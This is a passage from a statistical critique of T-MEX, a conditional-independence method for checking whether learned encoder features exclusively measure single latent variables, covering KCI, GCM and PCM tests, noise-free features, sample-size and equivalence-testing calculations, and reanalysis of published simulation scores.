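Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, developed a test that can detect changes in the average, the spread or the shape of a distribution. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is exp(−(a − b)²/2w²), which equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width w. The steps are:

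1. Compute the similarity of every pair of cases in F, in Zi and C together, and in C alone. This gives three n × n matrices.
2. Remove the part of the first two matrices that C can predict, using a form of regression based on the third.
3. Multiply the two remaining matrices and add up the diagonal of the result. This gives a sum of squared covariances between many functions of the residuals, so it is large if any of those functions are strongly related.
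4. Compare the sum with its distribution under the null hypothesis, which the researcher can simulate or approximate with a gamma distribution.

With enough data and a suitable kernel, KCI can detect any form of dependence. For any given distribution, its false-positive rate approaches α as the sample grows, but Shah and Peters note that no single sample size is large enough for all distributions. KCI also loses power when C contains many variables, because few cases are then similar in all of them. Yao, Huang and colleagues point out that most tests have this problem.

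Memory also limits the number of cases. Each matrix has about 17 million entries with 4,096 cases and 10 billion with 100,000, which takes 80 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery* (Strobl, Zhang and Visweswaran, 2017) presents faster approximations for large samples.

### Software

Kook and Lundborg (2024) provide GCM and PCM in the R package comets and the Python library pycomets, which Yao, Huang and colleagues used for their main experiments. In the R package, the user supplies F, Zi and C and can choose a regression method for each step. The default is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

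Two researchers can both report "PCM" after running quite different tests. The main simulation of Yao, Huang and colleagues used linear regressions, so someone who uses random forests has not repeated it. Some software makes this difference easy to overlook. For example, citk's *Generalised Covariance Measure (GCM) Test* documents a wrapper around pycomets whose first version always uses random forests. Researchers who publish a score should name the regression method as well as the test, and for PCM also the number of splits and the response variable.

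### Features without noise

Most statistical tests are designed for noisy measurements, but an encoder always gives the same output for the same image. If the listed latent variables determine everything in the image that affects the feature, they determine the feature exactly.

This causes a problem when F = h(Z1) and the researcher tests for an arrow from Z2. C contains Z1, which determines F, so a perfect regression of F on C would leave no residual. Any residual is therefore regression error. Making the error smaller does not necessarily help, because T divides by the standard deviation and so stays the same even if every residual of F shrinks to a millionth of its size.

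The standard guarantees do not cover this case. Shah and Peters's theorem requires the product of the true residuals to have a positive mean square, and here it is zero. Lundborg and colleagues' analysis of linear models also assumes that the response contains noise. Yao, Huang and colleagues state that the regressions in their experiments converge fast enough for PCM to be valid. That condition is separate from the noise requirement, and their framework treats features as noise-free functions of the latent variables.

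A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that:

- the regression of F on C has a typical error of a,
- the regression of Zi on C has a typical error of b,
- the two errors have a correlation of r across cases,
- the true residual of Zi has unit variance, and
- F contains independent noise with standard deviation s.

The regression errors then shift GCM's T by about

√n · r · a · b / √(s² + a²).

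With 4,096 cases, a = 0.05, b = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the shift is a negligible 0.16 if s = 1. If s = 0, a cancels out and the shift is √n · r · b = 3.2, so GCM would report a false arrow about nine times in ten. A more accurate regression of F would not help unless it also made the two errors less correlated.

The errors can easily be correlated. Random forests tend to predict values that are too low at the top of the range and too high at the bottom. If F and Zi both rise with Z1, both will have positive residuals when Z1 is high and negative residuals when it is low. Even so, PCM with random forests reported no false arrows in 50 datasets for the well-trained encoder of Yao, Huang and colleagues.

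One possible remedy is to add independent noise to the feature before testing it. This creates no new dependence and gives the feature a genuine residual, but it makes weak mixing harder to detect. The amount of noise in effect sets how much mixing the researcher is willing to ignore, so the researcher should fix it in advance and report it. If the distribution of Zi given C is known, the randomisation test is better because it remains valid for noise-free features.

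### When a linear regression is safe

Linear regressions avoid the problem if the average of Zi, given the other latent variables, is a linear function of them. This is true whenever the latent variables are jointly Gaussian, as in a linear causal model with Gaussian noise.

This is because least-squares residuals are exactly uncorrelated, within the sample, with every linear function of C. When the true relation between Zi and C is linear, the error in estimating it is also a linear function of C, so it contributes nothing to the mean product. Only the noise in Zi remains, and it is unrelated to F if the null hypothesis is true. This holds even if F is a highly non-linear function of its parent. The main simulation of Yao, Huang and colleagues meets the linearity condition because its latent variables come from a linear Gaussian model, which may explain why the p-values for absent arrows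 were spread roughly evenly.

Linear regressions are also safe if F is a linear function of its parents plus independent noise, however the latent variables are related. False arrows appear when F and Zi have similarly curved relations with C.

For example, let Z1 have a standard normal distribution, let Z2 = Z1² + e, where e is independent noise with unit variance, and let F = Z1². F is an exclusive measurement of Z1. But the best straight line for predicting either F or Z2 from Z1 is flat, so both residuals still contain Z1² and are strongly correlated. T is about 0.26√n, which is 2.6 with 100 cases and 8.3 with 1,000. The test therefore reports a false arrow from Z2, and more data strengthens the false result. Adding Z1² to the regressions would remove the arrow.

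### The calibration runs

Yao, Huang and colleagues tested how well T-MEX scales to many latent variables. They generated 5 to 50 latent variables from a non-linear model and made each feature an exact copy of one of them, so the correct score was always 0. They did 600 runs for each number of variables, applying GCM with linear regressions to 1,000 cases in each run.

| Latent variables | Absent arrows | False arrows expected at a 5% rate | Mean T-MEX score |
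|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 90 | 4.5 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 380 | 19 | 0.055 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 122.5 | 0.092 |

Yao, Huang and colleagues present these scores as evidence that the method remains reliable with many variables. But a test that worked as designed would have produced far more false arrows. With 50 variables, the mean score was less than a thousandth of what a 5% false-positive rate would give.

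One explanation is that they used the Bonferroni-Holm correction, although they do not mention it when describing these runs. The correction would leave false arrows in at most 5% of runs. This fits the five-variable result well, since the mean and standard deviation imply that 28 of the 600 runs (4.7%) had any disagreement. It fits the ten-variable result less well, because there were only two disagreements in 600 runs, and the correction would have allowed about 30 if the p-values were well-behaved.

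The other explanation is that the residuals vanish. When the feature is an exact copy of a variable in C, a linear regression predicts it perfectly, leaving only rounding errors. If these errors were purely random, the test would still report false arrows 5% of the time, because T does not depend on their size. But some of the rounding error comes from small errors in the regression coefficients. This part is a linear function of C, so it is uncorrelated with the residual of Zi. It increases the standard deviation in the denominator of T but adds nothing to the numerator, so T moves towards zero. If this part were twice as large as the random part, T would pass 1.96 only about once in 85,000 tests.

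This mechanism is inferred, but the mean scores of 0.01 for exact copies and 0.39 for noisy copies support it. The noisy scores had a standard deviation of 0.65, which together with their mean implies that at least 27 of the 100 noisy datasets had a disagreement. With an effective correction, only about five should have had false arrows. If Yao, Huang and colleagues treated the exact and noisy copies in the same way, vanishing residuals can explain the low score for exact copies, but a correction can't.

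The scaling runs might still have used a correction, and both explanations could be partly right. Neither fully explains the results for 50 variables, where the 55 disagreements came in clusters. The standard deviation of 0.96 implies that at least one run had 11 or more. Some of the disagreements could be missed arrows rather than false ones. In the non-linear model, a variable's parents can change its spread, which can produce extreme values. If a single extreme case dominates the products, T is close to 1 even for a real arrow.

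The low scores are weak evidence of how GCM would perform on a real encoder with 50 latent variables. Exact copies make false arrows unusually unlikely and true arrows as easy to find as possible. The copies are also linear functions of their parents, so the false arrows that linear regressions produce when features are curved could not appear in these runs. The computation is manageable, since all 2,500 tests for 50 variables took about 11 seconds.

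### Choosing a test

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026), a review of methods for learning causal graphs, matches partial correlation to jointly Gaussian variables, contingency tables to categorical ones, and kernel tests to continuous variables with non-linear relations. For learned features, the choice of test also depends on the sample size, the number of latent variables and what the researcher knows about their distribution. The sample sizes below are rough guides.

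| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The other latent variables take only a few values | Test for independence within each group | Needs enough cases in every group |
| The distribution of the latent variables is known | Randomisation test | Fails if the assumed distribution is wrong |
| Latent variables are jointly Gaussian, even if there are dozens | GCM with linear regressions | Misses symmetric effects such as squares |
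| Non-linear relations, few latent variables, up to a few thousand cases | KCI | Slow, and weaker as variables are added |
| Non-linear relations, several thousand cases or more | PCM with flexible regressions | Misses changes in spread alone |
| Non-linear relations, many latent variables, few cases | No good choice; collect more cases or justify a simpler model | A score of 0 means little |

If a feature may be noise-free, both KCI and PCM with flexible regressions need an extra check. The researcher can fit a curve that predicts the feature from its claimed parent and use the fitted values as an artificial feature. These values depend only on the claimed parent, so any other arrow the test produces for them is false. If false arrows appear in many more than 5% of tests across separate samples, the test is unsuitable for features of that shape, and an extra arrow for the real feature is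 not good evidence of mixing.

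## What mixing does to the result

Yao, Huang and colleagues controlled the mixing in a simulation. They trained an encoder to measure one latent variable, then tested its output with and without small multiples of two other variables added.

### The simulation

There are five latent variables. Each is the sum of its direct causes and independent Gaussian noise, e, with a variance of 1.

| Latent variable | Total variance | Variance left once the other four are known |
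|---|---|---|
| Z1 = e1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Z4 = Z1 + e4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Z5 = Z1 + Z4 + e5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Z2 = Z1 + Z5 + e2 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Z3 = Z1 + Z2 + e3 | 20 | 1 |

The last column determines how easily a test can detect mixing. Z2 has a total variance of 12. Most of this comes from Z1 and Z5, and knowing them leaves only the noise e2, with a variance of 1. But Z3 also carries information about Z2, because Z3 − Z1 equals Z2 plus the noise e3. Combining these two equally precise sources halves the remaining variance to 0.5. Z3 causes none of the other variables, so none of them carries information about e3, and Z3's remaining variance is 1.

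The encoder receives two views of these variables. An invertible neural network computes the first view from Z1 and Z2, and another computes the second from Z1 and Z3. The views share only Z1, so the theorem of Yao, Xu and colleagues implies that a perfectly trained encoder will output an invertible function of Z1. The claim for Z1, Z2 and Z3 is therefore V = (1, 0, 0). Yao, Huang and colleagues did not test for arrows from Z4 or Z5 because neither view depends directly on them. They still held Z4 and Z5 fixed in every test.

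Model A is an encoder trained for 50,001 steps. Model C adds the mixing to Model A's feature:

C = A + 0.2·Z2 − 0.1·Z3.

Model B is an encoder whose training stopped after 51 steps. For each model, Yao, Huang and colleagues generated 50 datasets of 4,096 samples and tested them using PCM with linear regressions.

### The scores of Models A and C

Model A, the encoder with the mean score of 0.12 mentioned earlier, scored 0 in 44 datasets and 1 in the other six. An exclusive feature would get about the same scores from a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

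Model C scored 2 in all 50 datasets. The tests found the arrows from Z2 and Z3 every time, as well as the claimed arrow from Z1. PCM with random forests also gave Model C a score of 2 in every dataset, as did KCI, which gave Model A a mean score of 0.04. In another simulation, with non-linear causal relations, a feature that mixed two variables correctly scored 1 in every dataset.

### Why the tests catch Model C

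When the other latent variables are fixed, Model C still varies with the part of Z2 that they don't explain. If w is a variable's weight in the feature and s is the standard deviation of its unexplained part, this variation has a standard deviation of |w|·s. For Z2, s is √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so |w|·s is about 0.14. For Z3, s is 1, so |w|·s is 0.1. Z3 has half the weight of Z2 but contributes only about 30% less, because the other variables explain less of its variation.

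The rest of Z2's variation doesn't help the test. Over the whole dataset, 0.2·Z2 has a standard deviation of 0.69, nearly five times 0.14, but most of that variation could equally well have come from the other variables.

Holding Z3 fixed matters here because the effects of Z2 and Z3 partly cancel. Z3 has a weight of −0.1 and rises by 1 when Z2 rises by 1, so if Z3 were free to vary, Z2 would appear to have a weight of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the weight of Z3 had been −0.2, Z2 would have appeared to have no effect. A test that holds Z3 fixed finds the full weight of 0.2 in both cases.

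Whether a test can detect a variation of 0.14 depends on what else makes the feature vary. In Model C, almost nothing else does, because the encoder has no random component and Model A depends almost entirely on Z1, which is fixed. The main disturbance is that a linear regression cannot completely remove Model A's feature if that feature is a slightly curved function of Z1.

We can estimate the size of this disturbance from the published R² values for Model C. They imply that A is close to −Z1, so A has a standard deviation of about 1. Z1 accounts for 99.8% of A's variance. If that figure comes from a straight-line fit, as seems likely, the curvature leaves residuals with a standard deviation of about 0.04. PCM's statistic T would then be around 30 for both Z2 and Z3, well above the threshold of 1.645.

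The experiment was therefore very easy. By the same calculation, PCM would detect a weight of only 0.003 on Z2 in about 80% of datasets, so the perfect result for a weight of 0.2 shows little about the method's limits. However, this sensitivity makes Model A's low score more convincing, because the tests would probably have detected even a small multiple of Z2 if Model A had kept one.

### How many samples a noisy feature needs

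Features from real data usually vary for reasons that are not on the list of latent variables, such as camera noise or changes in the background. Suppose the feature contains independent noise with standard deviation σ. Let u be the part of the second variable that the other variables leave unexplained. With those variables fixed, the feature varies by w·u plus noise. Its covariance with u is w·s² and its variance is w²s² + σ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the partial correlation:

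r = w·s² / (s·√(w²s² + σ²)) = w·s / √(w²s² + σ²).

With n samples, the test statistic has an average of about r√n and a standard deviation of about 1. For it to pass the two-sided 5% threshold of 1.96 in 80% of samples, its average must be 0.84 higher, at 2.80. The required sample size is therefore

n ≈ 2.80² / r² ≈ 7.85 / r².

With σ = 1, the noise is about as large as Model A's own variation. The test then needs about 400 samples for Z2, where r² is 0.02/1.02, and about 790 for Z3, where r² is 0.01/1.01. With σ = 0.3, roughly 45 samples would be enough for Z2 and roughly 80 for Z3.

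The claimed arrow is much easier to find. Z1 has an unexplained standard deviation of only 0.45, but its weight is close to 1 in size, so about 50 samples are enough even with σ = 1. The table shows the approximate chance of detecting each arrow into Model C at that noise level:

| Samples | Z1 (claimed) | Z2 (weight 0.2) | Z3 (weight −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 29% | 17% |
| 400 | over 99% | 80% | 51% |
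| 1,000 | over 99% | 99% | 88% |
| 4,096 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 100 samples, Model C would get a perfect score of 0 in about two-thirds of datasets, because the test would almost always detect the claimed arrow but usually miss both of the others.

These figures are for a test that uses every sample to look for the effect, such as GCM. With a single split, PCM uses only half of the samples in its final test, so for linear mixing it needs about 12.4/r² samples, or roughly 630 for Z2 and 1,250 for Z3. Averaging over several splits can recover some of this loss.

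Rearranging the first formula gives the smallest weight that a study can reliably detect. When the mixing is small compared with the noise, this is

w ≈ 2.8·σ / (s·√n).

With σ = 1 and 4,096 samples, it is about 0.06 for Z2 and 0.04 for Z3. Publishing these values next to a T-MEX score would show readers how much mixing the tests could have missed.

### Near-duplicate variables hide mixing

The smallest detectable weight grows as s shrinks, so mixing is hardest to detect when the second variable is strongly correlated with another. Suppose two latent variables have unit variance and a correlation of 0.99. Given one, the other has a variance of 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. With σ = 1, detecting a weight of 0.2 on the second variable would take about 9,900 samples, compared with about 200 if the two variables were independent.

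Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, describe the same problem in regression. They compare two ways of measuring how much a variable matters to a prediction. The first, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), makes the variable uninformative, retrains the model and measures how much worse the predictions become. The second shuffles the variable's values without retraining. LOCO falls to zero as the predictors become identical, because the retrained model can use the others instead. The shuffling measure depends only on the variable's weight and spread. They also show that LOCO is proportional to the t-statistic, which is usually used to test significance in regression.

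For a linear feature, LOCO in their definition equals w·s. A conditional-independence test therefore tests whether a variable is needed to explain the feature, given all the others. This is weaker than showing that the feature would change if someone changed only that variable.

How much mixing matters depends on how people will use the feature. Take F = Z1 + 0.2·Z2, where Z1 and Z2 have unit variance and a correlation of 0.99. While that correlation holds, the part of Z2 that Z1 doesn't predict contributes only about 0.06% of F's variance, and F works almost as well as a feature that measures Z1 alone. But if an intervention makes Z2 vary independently of Z1, Z2's contribution rises to about 4%. A researcher who had validated F on the original data would have had little warning of this increase.

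Near-duplicates also make the claimed arrow harder to find. In the same example with σ = 1, detecting the arrow from Z1, which has a weight of 1, takes about 400 samples. A smaller study could easily miss both arrows. It would then score 1 because the claimed arrow was missing, and the result would not reveal the mixing.

Choosing cases well can help more than enlarging the sample. Selecting cases by their latent values leaves the relevant independencies unchanged, so a researcher can look for cases in which the two variables differ. If this lowers their correlation from 0.99 to 0.5, detecting the weight of 0.2 takes about 270 samples instead of 9,900. In a simulator, the researcher can set the two variables independently.

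More data does not help if one variable is an exact copy of another. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that, under perfect correlation, the data cannot determine a measure of a variable's importance that corrects for correlation. Any confidence interval for that measure would be infinitely long. The corresponding cell of the result matrix W should then be marked as undecidable, because a 0 would wrongly count as support for exclusivity.

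### Large samples flag trivial mixing

A test can also be too sensitive, since even slight mixing becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. Trained encoders rarely separate the latent variables perfectly, so with enough data a good test would probably find an arrow from almost every latent variable to every feature.

This could happen even in the simulation above. Suppose Yao, Huang and colleagues had added 0.005·Z2 − 0.005·Z3 to Model A's feature. Based on the earlier estimate of the disturbance, linear PCM would have detected both additions in nearly every dataset. The feature would have scored 2, the same as Model C's, even though its mixing weights were 40 and 20 times smaller than Model C's.

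One of their other experiments may be a real case of this. They generated three latent variables with weak causal effects on one another and let one feature mix two of them. The correct score was 1, and the mean score was 1.01. But the features' mean correlation with their matching variables rounded to 1.0000, so the second variable added less than a tenth of a percent to the mixed feature's variance. Yao, Huang and colleagues present this as a success for T-MEX because the mixing was real and the correlations did not reveal it, but mixing on that scale would be harmless for many purposes.

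Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, prove a general version of this result for randomised trials. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Testing every feature for a treatment effect is meant to show which outcomes the treatment changed. But if many features respond slightly to the affected outcome, all of them become statistically significant as the sample or the effect grows. They call this the paradox of exploratory causal inference.

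In the paper's numerical illustration, one feature equals the affected outcome, and each of the others equals 0.01 times that outcome plus noise with unit variance. If the treatment raised the outcome by one standard deviation, an ordinary test would need about 314,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on one of the other features. If the treatment effect were ten times as large, the test would need about 3,100 cases.

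Correcting for multiple tests only postpones the problem to larger samples. With 1,000 features, a Bonferroni correction raises the number of cases at which the problem appears from 314,000 to about 960,000. The corrected threshold grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of features, but the test statistic grows with the square root of the sample size.

Mencattini and colleagues propose Neural Effect Search, which selects the feature with the strongest significant effect, holds it fixed, tests the rest again, and repeats until no significant effects remain. In experiments with photographs of faces, larger samples caused the standard methods to report a greater number of irrelevant features, while Neural Effect Search largely avoided this.

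This procedure would not fix T-MEX. It looks for the main feature behind each effect and discards features that respond only through leakage, but a researcher testing an encoder with T-MEX wants to know about that leakage. T-MEX also holds the other latent variables fixed already, so any dependence that remains is real mixing. The researcher needs a way to tell whether the mixing is large enough to matter.

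### Measuring the size of the mixing

The simplest improvement is to publish an estimate of the mixing with each test result. In the linear simulation, regressing the feature on all the latent variables would give this estimate. The estimated weights would be close to 0.2 and −0.1 for Model C, and close to 0.005 and −0.005 for the variant with trivial mixing. These weights would clearly distinguish the two features, even though both score 2.

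The estimate has to be on a sensible scale, because raw weights depend on the units of the latent variables. Two scales are common, and they give very different impressions of Model C:

| Measure | Z2 | Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feature's variance that only this variable explains | 3% | 1.5% |
| Change in the feature when this variable alone rises by one standard deviation, relative to the same for Z1 | 70% | 45% |

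The mixing looks slight on the first scale and severe on the second because Z2 and Z3 vary a great deal, but the other variables explain nearly all of that variation. The first scale is appropriate if the latent variables will keep their usual relationships when the feature is used, and the second is better if someone may intervene on them separately.

A non-linear feature has no single weight to report. In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) propose correcting LOCO for correlation by estimating what its value would be if the variable were independent of the others. Mencattini and colleagues measure leakage as the change in a feature's average when an intervention switches an outcome on, and count the feature as responding only if the change exceeds a chosen threshold. Both measures resemble the second scale.

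### Setting a tolerance

To decide whether the mixing is acceptable, the researcher needs both an estimate of it and a tolerance, which is the largest amount of mixing that would make no practical difference. For example, someone might accept a rain detector if opening an umbrella changes its output by at most a twentieth as much as rain does.

Equivalence testing uses such a tolerance to reverse the burden of proof. The null hypothesis in an ordinary test is that there is no mixing. In an equivalence test, it is that the mixing is at least as large as the tolerance, and the researcher needs evidence that it is smaller. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) points out that more data then makes equivalence easier to accept, whereas in an ordinary test it makes even tiny differences count against the claim. The researcher must choose the tolerance before collecting any data, since otherwise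 almost any feature could pass.

A confidence interval for the mixing weight is enough to carry out the test. Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, describes three possible verdicts:

- **Meaningful:** the whole interval lies outside the tolerance.
- **Negligible:** the whole interval lies inside the tolerance.
- **Unresolved:** the interval crosses the edge of the tolerance.

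T-MEX has no equivalent of the third verdict, "unresolved". If a noisy feature is tested on a small sample, T-MEX will usually record a 0, whereas the test with three verdicts will give a wide confidence interval and return "unresolved".

The usual 5% equivalence test corresponds to a 90% confidence interval. For a weight, this interval extends about 1.645·σ/(s·√n) on each side of the estimate, and it cannot fit inside the tolerance if it is wider than the tolerance itself. To have an 80% chance of declaring a weight negligible when it is really zero, a study needs about

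n ≈ 8.56·σ² / (s²·Δ²)

samples, where the tolerance runs from −Δ to Δ. With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.05, showing that mixing is negligible takes far more data than detecting a weight of 0.2:

| Second variable | Samples to detect a weight of 0.2 | Samples to show that a zero weight is below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 in the simulation (s² = 1) | 200 | 3,400 |
| Z2 in the simulation (s² = 0.5) | 400 | 6,900 |
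| Near-duplicate with a correlation of 0.99 (s² ≈ 0.02) | 9,900 | 172,000 |

So with this much noise, 4,096 samples would probably be enough to rule out meaningful mixing from Z3, but not from Z2.

A better test cannot get around this limit. Hait proves that separating negligible effects from meaningful ones depends on the ratio of the tolerance to the standard error, and that no procedure can do it reliably when this ratio is small. For the near-duplicate with 4,096 samples, the ratio is about 0.45. If a researcher only wants to distinguish weights below 0.025 from weights above 0.075, Hait's large-sample bound implies that the worst-case error rates for the two groups add up to at least 0.82. Always giving the same answer would produce a total of 1.

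Some researchers run an equivalence test only if the ordinary test finds no significant effect. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) describes this two-step scheme, which classifies each result as positive, negative or inconclusive. The scheme helps with small samples, because a failure to find mixing no longer counts automatically as evidence of exclusivity. It does not help with very large samples, because even trivial mixing is statistically significant in the first step and is classified as positive. To check exclusivity, it is better to run the equivalence test regardless of the ordinary test's result.

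The samples must also be independent, or the calculation will overstate their power to detect an effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language model internals, treats a non-significant result as evidence that an effect is absent only if its design could have detected that effect. In one analysis, the estimated interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, just inside the smallest detectable effect of 0.335. However, the 0.335 figure was based on 195 probes that came from only 75 prompts. If probes that shared a prompt added no new information, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.54. The video frames in ISTAnt raise the same problem.

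A version of T-MEX with a tolerance would count the supposedly absent arrows that turn out to be meaningful and list the unresolved ones separately. It would support a claim of exclusivity only if all the supposedly absent arrows were negligible and the claimed arrow was clearly present. The tests of the supposedly absent arrows would not need a Bonferroni-Holm correction. If one of those arrows is really as large as the tolerance, the claim can pass only if its test wrongly finds it negligible, which happens at most 5% of the time. But every test has to succeed, so a claim involving many latent variables needs more data than the table suggests.

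## What undertraining does to the result

An encoder can also mix variables because its training ended too early. Yao, Huang and colleagues tested only one such case, Model B, which had 51 training steps, compared with 50,001 for Model A.

Model B was trained for only 51 steps, whereas *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) reports 300,000 for an encoder in a similar simulation. The training settings followed for Model B use Adam, an optimiser that usually moves each weight by no more than the learning rate per step, here 0.0001. At that rate, no weight would have moved by more than about 0.005, so Model B is probably still close to the random network it started as. Its result therefore shows how T-MEX scores an almost untrained encoder, and a half-trained one might score differently.

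### One feature, three verdicts

The mean scores depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCM with linear regressions | 0.12 | 1.18 | 2 |
| PCM with random forests | 0 | 0.80 | 2 |
| KCI | 0.04 | 0.16 | 2 |

The means and standard deviations reveal how many of Model B's 50 datasets got each score. Under linear PCM, a mean of 1.18 implies that the scores add up to 59, and the standard deviation of 0.388 implies that their squares add up to 77. The only combination that fits is 41 ones and nine twos. The same calculation gives a single answer for KCI and a narrow range for random forests:

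| Test | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCM with linear regressions | 0 | 41 | 9 | 0 |
| PCM with random forests | 17–20 | 20–29 | 1–10 | 0–3 |
| KCI | 43 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

A score of 0 means the test detected the arrow from Z1 and no others. KCI would therefore have accepted the undertrained feature as an exclusive measurement of Z1 in 86% of datasets, and linear PCM in none.

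Yao, Huang and colleagues' conclusion that T-MEX "remains consistent across different test choices" holds for the order of the three models, but not for the verdict on Model B. The order of Models A and B is also uncertain under KCI, where two of Model A's datasets and seven of Model B's had a disagreement. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

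Someone checking a single encoder gets a pass or a fail, not a ranking, so the test is useful only if good encoders pass much more often than bad ones. Under KCI, Model A passed in 96% of datasets and Model B in 86%, so a pass is hardly evidence that an encoder is good. With random forests the rates were 100% and 34–40%, so the trained encoder was two and a half to three times as likely to pass. Only linear PCM separated the two clearly, with Model A passing in 88% of datasets and Model B in none.

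### A conflict in the published results

In their appendix, Yao, Huang and colleagues write that nearly all the p-values for Models B and C are below 0.05, and conclude that both features mix all three variables. This agrees with the scores for Model C but not for Model B. If all three p-values are below 0.05, the test reports all three arrows and the score is 2, but linear PCM gave a 2 in only nine of Model B's 50 datasets. Each of the other 41 must have had at least one p-value above 0.05, so at least 41 of Model B's 150 p-values (27%) were above 0.05.

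A Bonferroni-Holm correction can't explain the difference. When all three p-values are below 0.05, the procedure rejects none, one or all three hypotheses. It can't reject exactly two, because the threshold for the last one is 0.05. Rejecting one would give a score of 0 or 2, and rejecting all three would give 2. A score of 1 would require rejecting none, so all three p-values would have to be between 0.017 and 0.05. This could hardly happen in 41 of 50 datasets.

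The earlier, May 2025 version of the paper by Yao, Huang and colleagues has the same mean of 1.18, so a late change to the score is not the cause either. The description of the p-values may be imprecise, or the p-values and the scores may come from different runs.

### What Model B probably measures

Model B's rank correlations are 0.843 with Z1, 0.960 with Z2 and 0.991 with Z3. (A rank correlation compares the order of the cases and ignores the size of the gaps between them, so bending a feature without changing its order has no effect.)

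The last figure shows that Z3 affects the feature. Z1 and Z2 together explain 19 of Z3's 20 units of variance, so no function of them can correlate with Z3 above √(19/20) ≈ 0.975. The same limit applies to rank correlations.

Only the second view contains Z3, and in the method of Yao, Xu and colleagues each view has its own encoder. The simplest explanation is therefore that Model B's feature is the output of the second encoder and depends on Z1 and Z3. A feature equal to Z3 − 0.7·Z1 would have rank correlations of about 0.84, 0.96 and 1.00 with the three variables, which are close to the published values. Z3 would also tend to dominate the output of a nearly random network, because its standard deviation is about 4.5, while Z1's is 1.

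If this is right, the correct row of W is (1, 0, 1), and an error-free test would give a score of 1. Linear PCM gave that score in 41 of 50 datasets.

This is an inference, since the paper does not state which encoder produced the feature, and two details fit it poorly. First, nine datasets scored 2. If the extra disagreement was a false arrow from Z2, a test with a 5% false-positive rate should have produced only two or three such datasets. Second, the published correlation with Z2, 0.960, is slightly too high. In this simulation, Z1 adds nothing to a prediction of Z2 once Z3 is available, so a function of Z1 and Z3 that has a rank correlation of 0.991 with Z3 can reach at most 0.958 with Z2.

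Both details suggest a small trace of Z2 in the tested feature, possibly because the feature combined the outputs of the two encoders. If so, all three arrows would be real, the correct score would be 2, and linear PCM would have missed the weakest arrow most of the time. The appendix would be right about the mixing, even though its account of the p-values doesn't match the scores. The public code should show which encoder's output the tests used.

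### Why an undertrained feature is harder to judge

Model C is an easy case because its feature is almost a linear function of the latent variables. Regressing the feature on the latent variables leaves residuals of about 5% of the feature's standard deviation.

The relation between Model B's feature and Z3 is much more curved. Their rank correlation is 0.991, but Z3 explains only 87% of the feature's variance. A straight-line relation with the same rank correlation would explain about 98%. If the 87% comes from a straight-line fit, as seems likely, a linear regression on all the latent variables leaves residuals with a standard deviation about 36% as large as the feature's.

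A feature that rises with Z3 four times as steeply on one side of zero as on the other would show about this much curvature. Leaky ReLU units respond more weakly to negative inputs than to positive ones, so kinks like this are natural in an encoder built from them. Before training, the kinks are in arbitrary places. Where the feature is nearly flat, changing Z3 hardly changes it, so those cases contribute little to a test.

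The size of the mixing in Model B can't explain why KCI and random forests missed it. With the other variables fixed, Z3's average slope in Model B is about 0.20 of the feature's standard deviation. In Model C, the slopes are smaller, at 0.17 for Z2 and 0.12 for Z3, yet both tests found those arrows in every dataset. Curvature is the most likely reason for the difference, but it doesn't fully explain KCI's result. To give a score of 0, KCI had to find the arrow from Z1 and miss the one from Z3, although Z3's direct effect on the feature appears to be several times larger. A test that only lacked power should have missed the weaker arrow first. Yao, Huang and colleagues did not publish KCI's p-values for each arrow, so someone would need to repeat this experiment before drawing general conclusions about KCI.

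Linear PCM did better here partly because the latent variables are jointly Gaussian, which protects it from false arrows even when the feature is curved. With 4,096 samples, the average slope on Z3 was also large enough to detect despite the curvature.

### How exclusivity could develop during training

Neither the theorem of Yao, Xu and colleagues nor the error bound in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* predicts when a feature becomes exclusive during training. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) drops the assumption of perfect recovery and defines near-identifiability up to a chosen error. That definition suits real encoders better, but it applies to a finished representation and doesn't describe how the representation changes during training.

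In this simulation, the loss is a reason to expect exclusivity to come late in training. Training rewards the two encoders for producing matching outputs. If the first encoder returned Z1 + Z2 and the second returned Z3, their outputs would have a correlation of 0.975, even though the views share only Z1. The encoders can therefore get most of the reward while still relying heavily on variables they don't share. They need to drop Z2 and Z3 only to get the rest.

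A loss curve that has nearly flattened is weak evidence that the feature measures only the shared variable, especially if the latent variables are strongly correlated. A researcher who knows those variables can calculate how closely the encoders' outputs could match without isolating the shared one, and check that the trained encoders' outputs match more closely than that.

### A protocol for checkpoints

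A checkpoint is a saved copy of the encoder at some point in training. Testing several of them costs little, since Yao, Huang and colleagues needed less than a minute on an ordinary processor for their main T-MEX scores and causal estimates. The following procedure would have caught Model B:

1. **Save checkpoints at widely spaced steps,** for example 0, 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000. Fix the claimed matrix, the tests and the sample size before looking at any results.
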